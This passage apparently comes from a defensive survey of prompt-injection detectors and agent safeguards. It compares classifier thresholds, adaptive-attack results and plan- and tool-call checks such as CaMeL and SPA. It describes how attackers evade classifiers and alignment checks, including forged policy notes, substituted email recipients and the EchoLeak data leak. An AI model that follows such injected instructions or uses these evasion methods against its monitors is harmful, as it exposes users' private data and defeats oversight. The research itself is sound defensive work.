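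In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue for a false-positive rate much lower than 1%, because benign requests far outnumber attacks. Their own detector caught 65.3% of injections at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the first version of Prompt Guard caught 9.4%. The comparison favours their detector, which was trained on examples from the same benchmark. On the assumed million requests, both detectors would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Their detector would catch 653 attacks, for a precision of 40%, and Prompt Guard would catch 94, for a precision of 9%.

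In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested whether sending uncertain cases to a better reviewer avoids this problem. They paired each of three fast detectors with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. At a 1% false-positive rate, the fast detectors alone caught only 0.9–12.5% of attacks. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, each combined system had to send the reviewer about 92% of all inputs, and it still blocked 41–46% of benign inputs.

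The fast detectors gave very low scores to many of the attacks they missed. The attacks that Prompt Guard 2 86M missed scored 0.011 on average, so reviewing only prompts with middling scores would have let most of them through. The reviewer's threshold was unusually strict and had flagged 98.6% of benign inputs in an earlier calibration test. A less strict threshold would cause fewer false alarms.

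### What each error costs

Lan and colleagues give illustrative penalties of 1 for blocking a benign input, 100 for missing an attack and 0.5 for a review. With these penalties, their three systems averaged 1.35–1.39 per input. Blocking everything would have averaged only 0.12, because 88% of the test inputs were attacks. On the assumed million requests, blocking everything would average about 1.00 per request and allowing everything only 0.10. A policy that does well on a benchmark can therefore do badly on real traffic, even if the penalties are the same.

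The table illustrates this reasoning with an invented detector and the assumed million requests. The last three columns give the weighted total of errors, with each false alarm counted as 1 and each missed injection as 10, 100 or 1,000.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Missed injections | False alarms | Miss costs 10 | Miss costs 100 | Miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
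| 0.5 | 95% | 1.24% | 50 | 12,400 | 12,900 | 17,400 | **62,400** |
| 0.9 | 88% | 0.3% | 120 | 3,000 | 4,200 | **15,000** | 123,000 |
| 0.99 | 70% | 0.05% | 300 | 500 | **3,500** | 30,500 | 300,500 |

Each column has a different best threshold, shown in bold. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 70 more injections but raises about 9,400 more false alarms, or 134 for each extra injection caught. This is worthwhile only if a missed injection does more harm than 134 false alarms. An operator who doesn't know how common attacks are can use the same columns, because making attacks ten times rarer has almost the same effect as making each miss ten times less harmful.

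Counts from real traffic are a safer basis for setting the threshold than the score itself. If the score were calibrated, this table would be unnecessary. A gateway for which a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should then block anything with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being an attack, which means a threshold of about 0.01. But the attacks that Prompt Guard 2 86M missed in Lan and colleagues' test had scores averaging almost exactly 0.01, so that threshold would probably miss many of them.

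The harm from a false alarm depends on what the gateway does with a flag. Stopping the finance report may waste an hour of the analyst's time, whereas another automatic check may take only a second. But at the default threshold of 0.5, a standard probe in Kale and Vishwanath's tests would have sent 315,000 of every million tool results for another check, which would take about 88 hours at one second each. Training the probe with closely matched harmless examples reduced this to 74,000 results, or about 21 hours.

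### Choosing a threshold from your own traffic

Kale and Vishwanath also show why the threshold should be set using data from the application that will use it. They trained a word-frequency filter on some applications, tested it on others, and measured how many of the attacks that had fooled the agent it caught. The filter caught 87% of these attacks when they set the threshold to flag 1% of the new application's own normal tool results, but 38% when they set it to flag 1% of normal results in the training applications. Setting a threshold this way requires no examples of attacks, but estimating recall still requires them.

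An operator can choose a threshold as follows:

1. **Collect normal traffic.** Save text in exactly the form the gateway will score, along with its source and the task it belongs to. Include rare but legitimate material, such as security policies, error messages and exported chats. If there is too little of it, write harmless passages that use attack vocabulary and place them in realistic documents, as *CAPTURE* (2025) did for six subject areas.
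2. **Read the highest-scoring items.** Some may be real injections. If attacks make up 0.1% of the sample and nobody removes them, a threshold that flags the top 0.1% could be far too high.
3. **Prepare a recall test.** Put known injections into copies of your own tool results, documents and messages. Leave out any that the detector may have trained on.
4. **Count errors at several thresholds.** Record recall and false alarms separately for each source, then replay whole tasks to find out how many would stop. This includes the effect of dependence, which the formula for independent checks leaves out.
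5. **Estimate the costs.** For a miss, multiply the likely damage by the chance that the injection changes what the agent does. For a false alarm, include the lost work and the time someone spends reviewing it. Choose the threshold with the lowest total cost that also keeps the number of flags within what reviewers can handle.
6. **Consider separate thresholds.** A supplier's invoice may deserve a lower threshold than an internal ledger. Base the difference on the source the gateway has recorded. Shire and Kim warn that an attacker could exploit a threshold that depends on the format of the text.
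7. **Check the result on fresh traffic.** A threshold usually does better on the data used to choose it. To be 95% confident that a false-positive rate is below 0.1%, you need about 3,000 independent benign items without a single false alarm. Liu's 1% threshold for AgentDojo, by comparison, depended on about six benign tool results.
8. **Repeat the process after a change.** New tools, document types and detector versions can all shift the scores. Even retraining the same detector on the same data can do so. Across Shire and Kim's five training runs, the threshold that gave DeBERTa its best F1 on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.90.

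## Testing the classifier against attackers who adapt

A fixed test set contains injections whose authors never saw the classifier under test. If the classifier catches 95% of them, the operator learns little beyond its recall on those texts. An adaptive attacker revises attempts in response to the defence and needs to find only one injection that, like the other 5%, the classifier misses.

Repetition alone helps the attacker, for the same reason that false alarms add up over a task. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one success would be 40% after ten attempts and 99.4% after 100. Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual chances can be lower or higher. Resending the same text doesn't help if the classifier always gives it the same score, but an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than these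 figures imply.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on 12 published defences. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks exceeded 90% success against most of them. An automated attack that received the detector's score after each attempt succeeded more than 90% of the time against Prompt Guard, ProtectAI's detector and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Human attackers in a contest with over 500 participants also succeeded in every scenario. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

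### A miss in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider's email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's documents and messages, leak internal data without the victim clicking on anything. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper named after the flaw, the email got past Microsoft's injection classifier and two later controls on what Copilot could send out.

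Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the service and knew of no attacks on customers. The case shows that a determined researcher could find a text that a large company's deployed classifier missed, and that the miss could expose private data. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many other injections the classifier caught, so its recall can't be calculated from this one miss.

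### LLMail-Inject: 839 people against five defences

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) measured how much effort such a search takes by running a public contest. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send an email its user hadn't requested. The user asked the assistant to summarise recent emails or answer a question about them. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts in two phases. They knew how the defences worked and learned after each attempt which conditions they had met, but they couldn't see the assistant's reply.

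There were five defences:

- Spotlighting, which marks the emails as data and tells the model not to follow instructions in them
- Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a text classifier
- a language model acting as judge
- TaskTracker, a linear probe that looks for a change in a model's internal vectors after it reads the emails
- all of these together

The organisers set the detectors' thresholds to keep false-positive rates below 5% on an earlier test set and 300 synthetic emails. An attempt succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, no active detector flagged it, and the assistant called the email tool with the right arguments.

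Fewer than 1% of attempts in the first phase succeeded, but teams could keep trying. The table gives first-phase results for the three detectors, then their recall when the organisers later replayed attacks from both phases. The first column covers teams that tried to steal a profit forecast from an assistant running GPT-4o mini, and the second averages over all the tasks.

| Detector | Teams that succeeded | Average failed attempts before a team's first success | Recall, first-phase attacks | Recall, second-phase attacks |
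|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The judge caught 99.4% of the first-phase attacks, yet nearly a third of the teams that tried to steal the forecast got past it. Recall is measured per email, and many of the emails were aimed at other defences, whereas the first column is measured per attacker. An operator who expects persistent attackers needs a per-attacker figure as well. The number of attempts varied enormously between teams, and the average covers only teams that succeeded.

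The replay used stricter thresholds than the contest. The detectors raised no false alarms on the synthetic emails, though real emails may be harder to classify.

For the second phase, the organisers blocked close variants of earlier attacks. The text classifier hadn't changed, but its recall was 18 percentage points lower on the new attacks. TaskTracker's recall rose, so new attacks don't weaken every detector. The organisers also updated the defences, and nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o mini in this phase. Because they made several changes at once, the contest can't show which of them mattered.

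The results also give a reason to use a classifier. In the first phase, about 19% of the emails the detectors flagged had made the assistant call the email tool, compared with 4% of the unflagged emails. Wording that gets past a detector may be less effective on the model, though many of the unflagged emails may have been weak attempts.

The contest's models are old, but its attacks still work on some later models. Attacks on GPT-5 with high reasoning succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on earlier agent benchmarks, but 22.8% of the time when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest.

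### BrowseSafe++: real injections, before and after revision

*BrowseSafe++*, from October 2026, automates the attacker and compares an agent's results with and without a classifier. It contains 38,675 pairs of web pages, each made up of an attacked page and a clean copy. Most of the injections come from live websites that a browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026.

Real injections make a fixed test more realistic, but this collection excludes any that all of the researchers' detection tools missed. The researchers searched for injections with an AI classifier and 25 text patterns, then kept only those that a panel of three models recognised. A classifier's recall is therefore probably higher on this collection than on real traffic.

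Even this collection was difficult for general models. GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of those tested, about 91 out of 100, but flagged 14–15% of clean pages. Across 15 models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that case in a separate detection test.

In the adaptive test, an attacking system had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. It started with the original injection and revised it after each failure. The original injections succeeded on 0.5–4.0% of tasks, depending on the agent's model. With revision, attacks succeeded on 31% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79–95% for the other five models.

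The researchers then placed their own detector in front of an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead and continued with the task.

| Measure | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack success, up to 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack success, up to 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
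| Attack success, up to 64 attempts, when the aim was to change files, messages or other stored data | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

On a fixed test, the detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections. Against revised injections, it lowered the attack success rate by 19 percentage points after eight attempts, but by only 9 after 64. It also flagged 6.9% of clean pages. Of the 862 attacks that succeeded despite the detector, 848 were on pages it had let through.

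The attacker gained more from revising its attacks than from repeating them. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of fooling the undefended agent, at least one of eight attempts would succeed on 28% of tasks (1 − 0.96⁸), but the actual figure was 79%.

The test favoured the attacker by resetting the environment after every failure and using a critic model to examine the agent's actions and work out why the attack had failed. Someone who hides text in a supplier's invoice would rarely learn so much, so the results after a few attempts may be a better guide to that kind of attack than those after 64.

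The same caution applies to injection figures in a system card, the report a laboratory publishes about a model. An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless the card states how many attempts the attacker had and whether safeguards outside the model were on.

### Whole pages and isolated injections

A test can also mislead by giving the classifier the wrong amount of text. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attacks web agents in a sandbox and revises its attempts after failures. It found 44 attacks that achieved their aims on test websites modelled on real kinds of site, such as a forum and a marketplace.

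No detector ran during these attacks, so the system never tried to evade one. Afterwards, the researchers tested nine detectors on 817 browser states that contained an injection, 109 clean ones and 79 injections on their own. A browser state is the text an agent receives about the page it is viewing. The table shows six of the detectors.

| Detector | Injected browser states flagged | Clean browser states flagged | Isolated injections flagged |
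|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 32.2% | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 89.5% | 98.2% | 55.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 15.8% | 0% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.3% | 0% | 59.5% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 22.5% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 3.4% | 2.8% | 1.3% |

ProtectAI v2 had by far the highest recall, but it flagged clean states even more often than injected ones.

A classifier's results on isolated injections don't reliably predict its results on whole pages. Llama Guard 4 flagged most of the isolated injections but few of the same kind inside a page, while DataSentinel did much better with the page than without it. Syros and colleagues don't establish why. The effect differs between classifiers, so an operator can't correct for it with a simple rule and has to test with text in the form that the gateway will send.

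Prompt Guard 2 caught most of the injections in Liu's AgentDojo tests but very few here, which shows how much a result can depend on the attacks.

These figures are rough because the 817 injected states came from only 31 original ones, and 109 clean states are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. The Llama Guard models are general safety classifiers, so their low recall on injections is less surprising. Even so, none of the nine detectors combined high recall with few false alarms, even though the attacker hadn't tried to evade them.

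### Injections that stay close to the user's task

Many test injections contain instructions plainly unrelated to the user's request. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested injections that leave most of the right answer intact but make it wrong or harmful. For example, a user asks for an announcement of a workshop that starts at ten, and the planning notes contain an injected instruction to give the start time as eleven. Another injection slightly changes the amount of a recurring payment.

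Both kinds of injection were tried on seven models, with three attempts per task. The table gives results for four of these models on language tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents.

| Model | Unrelated request | Wrong but similar answer | Harmful but similar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
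| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |

Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, looks almost safe when injections make unrelated requests, but it gave the attacker's wrong answer in more than a third of cases when they sought one. Nobody adapted these injections to a particular model, so the increase came from what the attacker asked for. The study found the same pattern in agents that use tools, although there it checked success differently for the two kinds of injection.

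These tests covered models, not classifiers, but a classifier would face the same problem as with the forged ledger note, because a line asking for an eleven o'clock start could be an attack or a genuine correction. A detector that checks whether a passage fits the user's task, as PromptSleuth does, would probably let the line through.

Reviewers disagree about some labels, even though they have more information than a gateway classifier that reads only the passage. For the language tasks, a model checked each proposed answer against the original task and kept those it classified as wrong or harmful. Three experts then reviewed a sample and, by majority vote, upheld 91.3% of the "wrong" labels and 86.7% of the "harmful" ones. A test set of this kind therefore contains mislabelled examples.

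### Running an adaptive test

For the finance assistant, a tester could define a successful attack as one that makes the assistant send the report to an outsider or put a wrong total in it. The tester should record separately whether the classifier flagged the text and whether the attack achieved its aim, because an unflagged injection may still fail. A completed report is not evidence of safety, because in the BrowseSafe++ test with the detector on, the agent also finished the user's task in 182 of the 194 attacks that changed stored data. The tester should also run each task without an injection and, as Gong and colleagues do, exclude any error that also occurs in that run.

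The attacks should be sorted into families, such as explicit overrides, role spoofing and requests close to the task. Some families should be left out of both training and the choice of threshold, so that the test measures recall on unfamiliar attacks. Keeping paraphrases of one prompt in the same split, as PIDS-Bench does, is necessary but not enough, because other attacks from the same family can still appear in training. It is also useful to hold out the newest attacks, because attacks keep diversifying. BrowseSafe++ counted 481 combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal by the end of 2025, and 614 by September 2026.

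The tester should put each injection in a complete invoice, web page or tool result, in the format the gateway scores. Format can affect recall more for some kinds of attack than for others. In BrowseSafe++, converting pages to Markdown lowered recall by 14–16 percentage points for three kinds of attack, including role manipulation, but by only 4 points for explicit overrides. The tester should also score a copy of each document without the injection. If the classifier flags both copies, it is probably reacting to the document rather than the injection.

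A reasonable test gives human and automated attackers up to 64 attempts per task, in a sandbox with invented data. In one round, they learn only whether the attack worked, and in another they also see the classifier's score. The second round matters most for a detector that anyone can download, such as Prompt Guard 2, because an attacker can test texts on a private copy without contacting the gateway. The classifier and its threshold need to stay fixed throughout, or the results will mix several defences.

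The report should put these figures side by side, with the classifier on and off where that applies:

- recall for each family of attack, including the held-out ones
- the false-positive rate on clean copies, at the same threshold
- attack success after 1, 8 and 64 attempts
- the share of harmless tasks that the agent completes

A good result applies only to the attackers and budget tested. If no attack succeeds on 100 separate tasks, the same attackers could still succeed on about 3% of similar tasks, and a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

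### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

No test can cover every possible attack, and *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no fast filter can be guaranteed safe for every language model.

Take any source of harmless prompts, provided the prompts are varied enough. The theorem states that there is a language model, and an efficient way to generate prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish those prompts from the harmless ones. For any such filter, on these prompts,

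recall ≈ false-positive rate.

If the filter passes nearly all harmless prompts, it also passes nearly all of the attacks.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. The attacker can quickly create a puzzle that hides a harmful request inside text that looks ordinary. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a faster filter finishes too early to detect it.

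The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers consider plausible but haven't proved. It also assumes that the filter can't inspect the model's architecture and weights while in use and has much less computing time than the model. The last two assumptions describe most gateway classifiers well, since operators choose small detectors for their speed.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that the finance assistant runs on one, and it gives no recall figure for any real classifier. Like Pant and colleagues' result about instructions and data, it rules out a general guarantee but not a low error rate in practice. A slower, more powerful filter would not necessarily be enough. Two further theorems cover much stronger filters, but in one the model and the attacker share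 a secret key, and in the other the attacker uses a public key associated with the model.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. That conclusion is broader than their theorem about prompts, which doesn't apply to checks on what the model tries to do. A separate theorem covers filters on a model's output, but only where harm is difficult to judge. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. For example, it is easy to check whether the finance report is about to go to an outside address, however well the attacker has hidden the request.

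## Checking plans and actions when the classifier misses an injection

A gateway classifier has to detect hostile wording in text. Other checks examine what the agent is about to do, such as sending a particular file to a particular address. These checks need a record of what the user asked for and what the operator permits. *Environment Steering* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act at planning, before a tool call, or after a tool result. A classifier that reads tool results belongs to the last group, so an operator can still add checks at the other two points.

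### Checking the recipient of the finance report

Suppose the supplier's invoice contains a polite request, presented as part of the task, to send the finished report to an address outside the company. The classifier gives it a low score, and the assistant plans to use the new address. It still opens the right files, checks the totals and drafts the report. Then it requests one call to the email tool, with a recipient, a subject and an attachment.

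The software that carries out tool calls can compare the recipient with the manager's address in the company directory, find that they differ and hold the email. This check doesn't depend on the wording of the invoice or on why the address is wrong, so it would also catch a mistake the model made without an injection.

The rule works only if the correct address comes from somewhere the attacker can't write to. The analyst named her manager, and the directory supplies the address. If she had asked the assistant to reply to whoever sent the latest invoice, the correct address would come from untrusted text. The rule also doesn't check the attachment, so a report with a wrong total would still go to the right person.

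The check has to cover the arguments of each call, not just which tools the agent may use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injection can make it send confidential data in a plausible message.

Checking a tool call's arguments against rules can be fast. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gateway that extracts the text from a call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The checks added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. The gateway blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' own suite and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries that resembled SQL injection. But only two of the attacks were attempts to send data out. An email to an outsider looks like any other email, so the patterns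 would be little help without a policy on recipients.

Nobody can write a rule for every request in advance, so some designs use a language model to judge each tool call. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate model the system prompt, the user's request, the proposed call and a short record of earlier calls, but not the raw text of any document. The model checks whether this assistant should use the tool at all, whether the call serves a goal the user set, and whether its arguments match the people and things the user named. An email call with a substituted recipient fails the last check.

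When a call fails the audit, the agent receives an explanation and proposes a replacement, which runs without a second audit. An operator who copies this design should audit the replacement too, at least for emails and payments.

AgentVisor lowered the attack success rate to 0.65%, while completed tasks fell by 1.45% on average. This result is less impressive for indirect injection because six of the seven attack styles succeeded less than 4% of the time on AgentDojo with no defence. Only the seventh, at 45%, was a serious threat. All seven were hand-written, so the test doesn't show how well the auditor would stop an adaptive attacker.

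### AlignmentCheck and the agent's reasoning

If an injection changes the goal, as with the file for an outside auditor, the mismatch with the user's request may show only in the whole sequence of calls. AlignmentCheck looks for this kind of mismatch. It and Prompt Guard 2 are part of LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source safeguards that Meta released in April 2025. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, a language model receives a few worked examples and checks the agent's reasoning and actions against the user's stated objective. AlignmentCheck examines the whole record of the run, whereas PlanFlip's two plan checks examine only the planned steps.

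*Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that LlamaFirewall lowered attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7% across ten models. That result is for the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AlignmentCheck. The article also reports that AlignmentCheck alone detected 83% of attacks on a private dataset, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. If it ran after each of the assistant's twelve passes and false alarms were independent, it would interrupt about 26% of harmless reports at that rate. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) call AlignmentCheck "still experimental".

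Its main weakness is that the record it reads may contain the argument that misled the agent. Suppose the invoice claims that company policy now requires an outside auditor to approve every report. The assistant's reasoning repeats the claim, so the email appears to the auditing model to serve the user's goal. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates attacks that evade alignment checks like LlamaFirewall's, even when advanced models do the checking.

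Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, accept that some security decisions need a model's judgement, but recommend giving the model only narrow, structured information and a narrow question to answer. AgentVisor follows much of this advice, though its summaries of earlier results could still carry some of an attacker's claims. Restricting what the auditor reads also makes legitimate actions harder to verify. Without the note about restated travel costs, the auditor has less evidence that the assistant has a good reason to open another file.

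### How CaMeL fixes the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent documents from changing the plan in the first place. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) and Girrens and Wang describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes the plan as a program.
2. An interpreter runs the program. The privileged model never sees the values that the tools return.
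3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a "quarantined" model reads the text. This model has no tools and can't change the program.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may receive it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy for that tool.

For the finance report, the program would find the ledgers and invoices, have the quarantined model extract the figures, add them up, draft the report and send it to the address from the directory. The hostile request in the invoice reaches only the quarantined model. It may corrupt that model's output, but the model can only return a value, such as a false travel cost. The model can't add another email, and the program doesn't take the recipient from the model's answer.

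*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection. The fixed program protects the control flow, so untrusted data can influence which of the plan's existing branches runs but can't add a branch. The policies protect the data flow by limiting which values a permitted step may use. If the program took the recipient's address from a file, only a policy could stop it from using an attacker's address. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a policy that lets the agent create a calendar event only if all the attendees are trusted.

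*Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows that the control-flow guarantee can fail when several CaMeL agents work together, even though it holds for each of them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a gap within a single agent. When CaMeL retries a failed program, each new attempt starts with no record of its dependence on earlier error messages. CaMeL censors those messages, which reduces the risk but provides no formal guarantee.

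*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a less favourable result from rerunning CaMeL on the benchmark's 16 banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 37.5% of the tasks, about half as many as with them off, but some injections succeeded when they were off. Comparisons of such systems therefore need security and completion figures from the same settings.

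This loss may be avoidable. Randori, the system that *The LLMbda Calculus* proposes, completed about twice as many of these tasks as CaMeL with enforcement on, and only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which controls information flow but keeps the ordinary ReAct loop. TACIT completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL and blocked all but one injection. In the exception, the agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack.

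### How SPA tracks trust through a plan

CaMeL writes its plans in a subset of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises this choice because features such as exceptions make it hard to tell in advance where data can go. SPA, which Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, uses a much smaller language with six kinds of step. SPA's planner runs once for each request, and software checks the complete plan before any tool runs.

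SPA gives every value a confidentiality label, *C*, and an integrity label, *I*, which records how far the value can be trusted. With simple numerical levels, data can flow from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if

C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(s) ≥ I(d).

The destination must be cleared for the data's level of sensitivity, and the data must be as trustworthy as the destination requires. When a step combines several values, the result takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. A summary of an untrusted invoice is therefore untrusted, and so is any action that depends on an untrusted value in an "if" statement.

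Suppose the ledgers and the directory have integrity 3, the supplier's invoice has integrity 1, and the email tool requires 3. The manager's address passes, but the report has integrity 1 because it includes a figure from the invoice. SPA rejects a call if any argument is below the tool's requirement, so it rejects this plan even though the recipient is correct. The operator could lower the requirement to 1, but then an address taken from the invoice would also pass. Girrens and Wang suggest separate requirements for each argument as future work, which would solve the problem in this example.

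They tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, using 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked runs.

| Setting | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Fixed plan and labels | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed plan, real tool descriptions hidden | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Fixed plan and labels, real tool descriptions hidden | 6.7% | 0.0% |

With the real tool descriptions visible, only four attacks succeeded against the fixed plan. The labels stopped those four but caused SPA to reject about 53% of runs. AgentDojo mostly tests injected instructions, which a fixed plan can ignore, so on these figures alone the labels hardly seem worth that many rejections. They matter more when a false account number or address enters a step the user requested.

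The labels also stay with results that SPA saves for later. The planner can use a description of a saved invoice in a new plan, but it doesn't receive the invoice's contents. On a version of AgentDojo that spreads tasks over several requests, attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs with labels, and the agent completed 35.3% of harmless tasks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that this benchmark is a weak test of attacks stored in memory for later.

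### When the plan's own inputs are tainted

CaMeL and SPA both treat the user's request as trusted, including any supplier's email that the analyst has pasted into it. SPA gives values copied from the request the same label as the request itself, so an attacker's address in the pasted email could count as trusted, and the labels would then help the attack. A classifier that reads pasted text can still help, and so can a separate rule about recipients.

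Hostile tool descriptions can also reach SPA's planner in its normal mode. In the alternative mode, a model uses the request to write descriptions of the tools the task should need, and the planner works from those. Software then tries to match them to real tools. This keeps hostile descriptions away from the planner, but about three-quarters of runs failed at the matching stage. For now, most operators would do better to review the descriptions of a small set of tools and block any later changes.

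Users sometimes deliberately let a document set the agent's task. In *SIEVE*, Liang, Hu and colleagues examined all 19 attacks that beat their own defence on the AgentLure benchmark. In each case, the user had asked the agent to carry out a task described in an outside source, and the attacker had replaced the description. One user asked the agent to follow the action item in a calendar event, which the attacker had replaced with an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider. Nothing in the agent's record could show that the action item was false. Liang and colleagues conclude that detecting such a replacement requires evidence from outside the record, such as an authenticated copy of the original.

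### When a task has to change course

Fixed plans do well on AgentDojo partly because its tasks rarely require replanning. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that do. Their own benchmark has 60 tasks, which take about seven steps on average. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party.

CaMeL completed far fewer tasks under these conditions. Among the classifiers, ProtectAI's detector and PIGuard mistook helpful instructions for injections, which reduced task completion to nearly zero, and Prompt Guard 2 didn't provide enough security. These tests used GPT-4o, so the exact rates are out of date, but a newer model wouldn't solve CaMeL's basic problem, which is that its plan can't change.

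One solution is to plan for every contingency. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. Its plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo. About 24 of those branches depended on a language model's judgement. Untrusted content can influence each of these choices, but only among options already in the plan. The finance plan could include a branch that opens a later file whenever a document mentions a correction. This would handle the genuine note about travel costs, but a forged note could trigger the same branch.

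The alternative is to allow replanning but control it. Xiang and colleagues separate the plan, which describes how the agent might complete the task, from the policy, which defines what it may do. Both can change during the task, but only if a separate component approves the changes. The researchers warn against letting a model rewrite the policy after reading unrestricted tool results, because an attacker could then influence the policy as well as the plan.

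Similarly, before the task starts, SIEVE draws up a graph of the expected tool calls and the source of each argument. Ordinary code approves calls that match the graph. A language model assesses any other call, and SIEVE combines that assessment with other signals, such as the tool's risk, to decide whether to approve the call, block it or ask the user.

On AgentLure, where agents have to work out many details from what they read, SIEVE lowered attack success from 33.1% to 5.9%, and agents using it completed 97.5% of harmless tasks. With IPIGuard, which follows a tool graph made in advance, 2.8% of attacks succeeded, but agents completed 42.5% of harmless tasks. When an attacking model was given SIEVE's scoring policy and rewrote each injection once, attack success rose to 7.5%. An attacker who rewrote each injection more than once might succeed more often.

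### LivePI: filtering prompts and authorising tool calls

In *LivePI* (May 2026), Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban tested a classifier-like filter together with a check before tool calls. They ran the agent OpenClaw on a real server, with test email and chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. Their 169 attacks arrived by seven routes and had five aims, including sending out private information and transferring money.

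| Model | Attack success rate, all 169 cases | Email, 50 cases | Local documents, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 2% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% | 6% | 12% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 20% | 34% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% | 6% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 12% | 30% |

The totals depend heavily on the mix of attack routes. All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded against every model, and they account for 15 of the 18 successes against Claude Opus 4.6. Zhao and colleagues traced this to OpenClaw's code, which assigned the user role to messages from anyone in the group, so the attacker didn't need to forge a role marker. The operator can fix this kind of mistake, which a better model may not correct.

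The defence has two layers. A filter first searches prompts and retrieved text for known injection patterns. Before each tool call, fixed rules then allow the call, block it or send it to a person, based on the tool, its arguments, the filter's findings and whether the session has already handled untrusted content. A flag from the filter can therefore influence a later decision without stopping the agent immediately, much like the graded responses available at a gateway.

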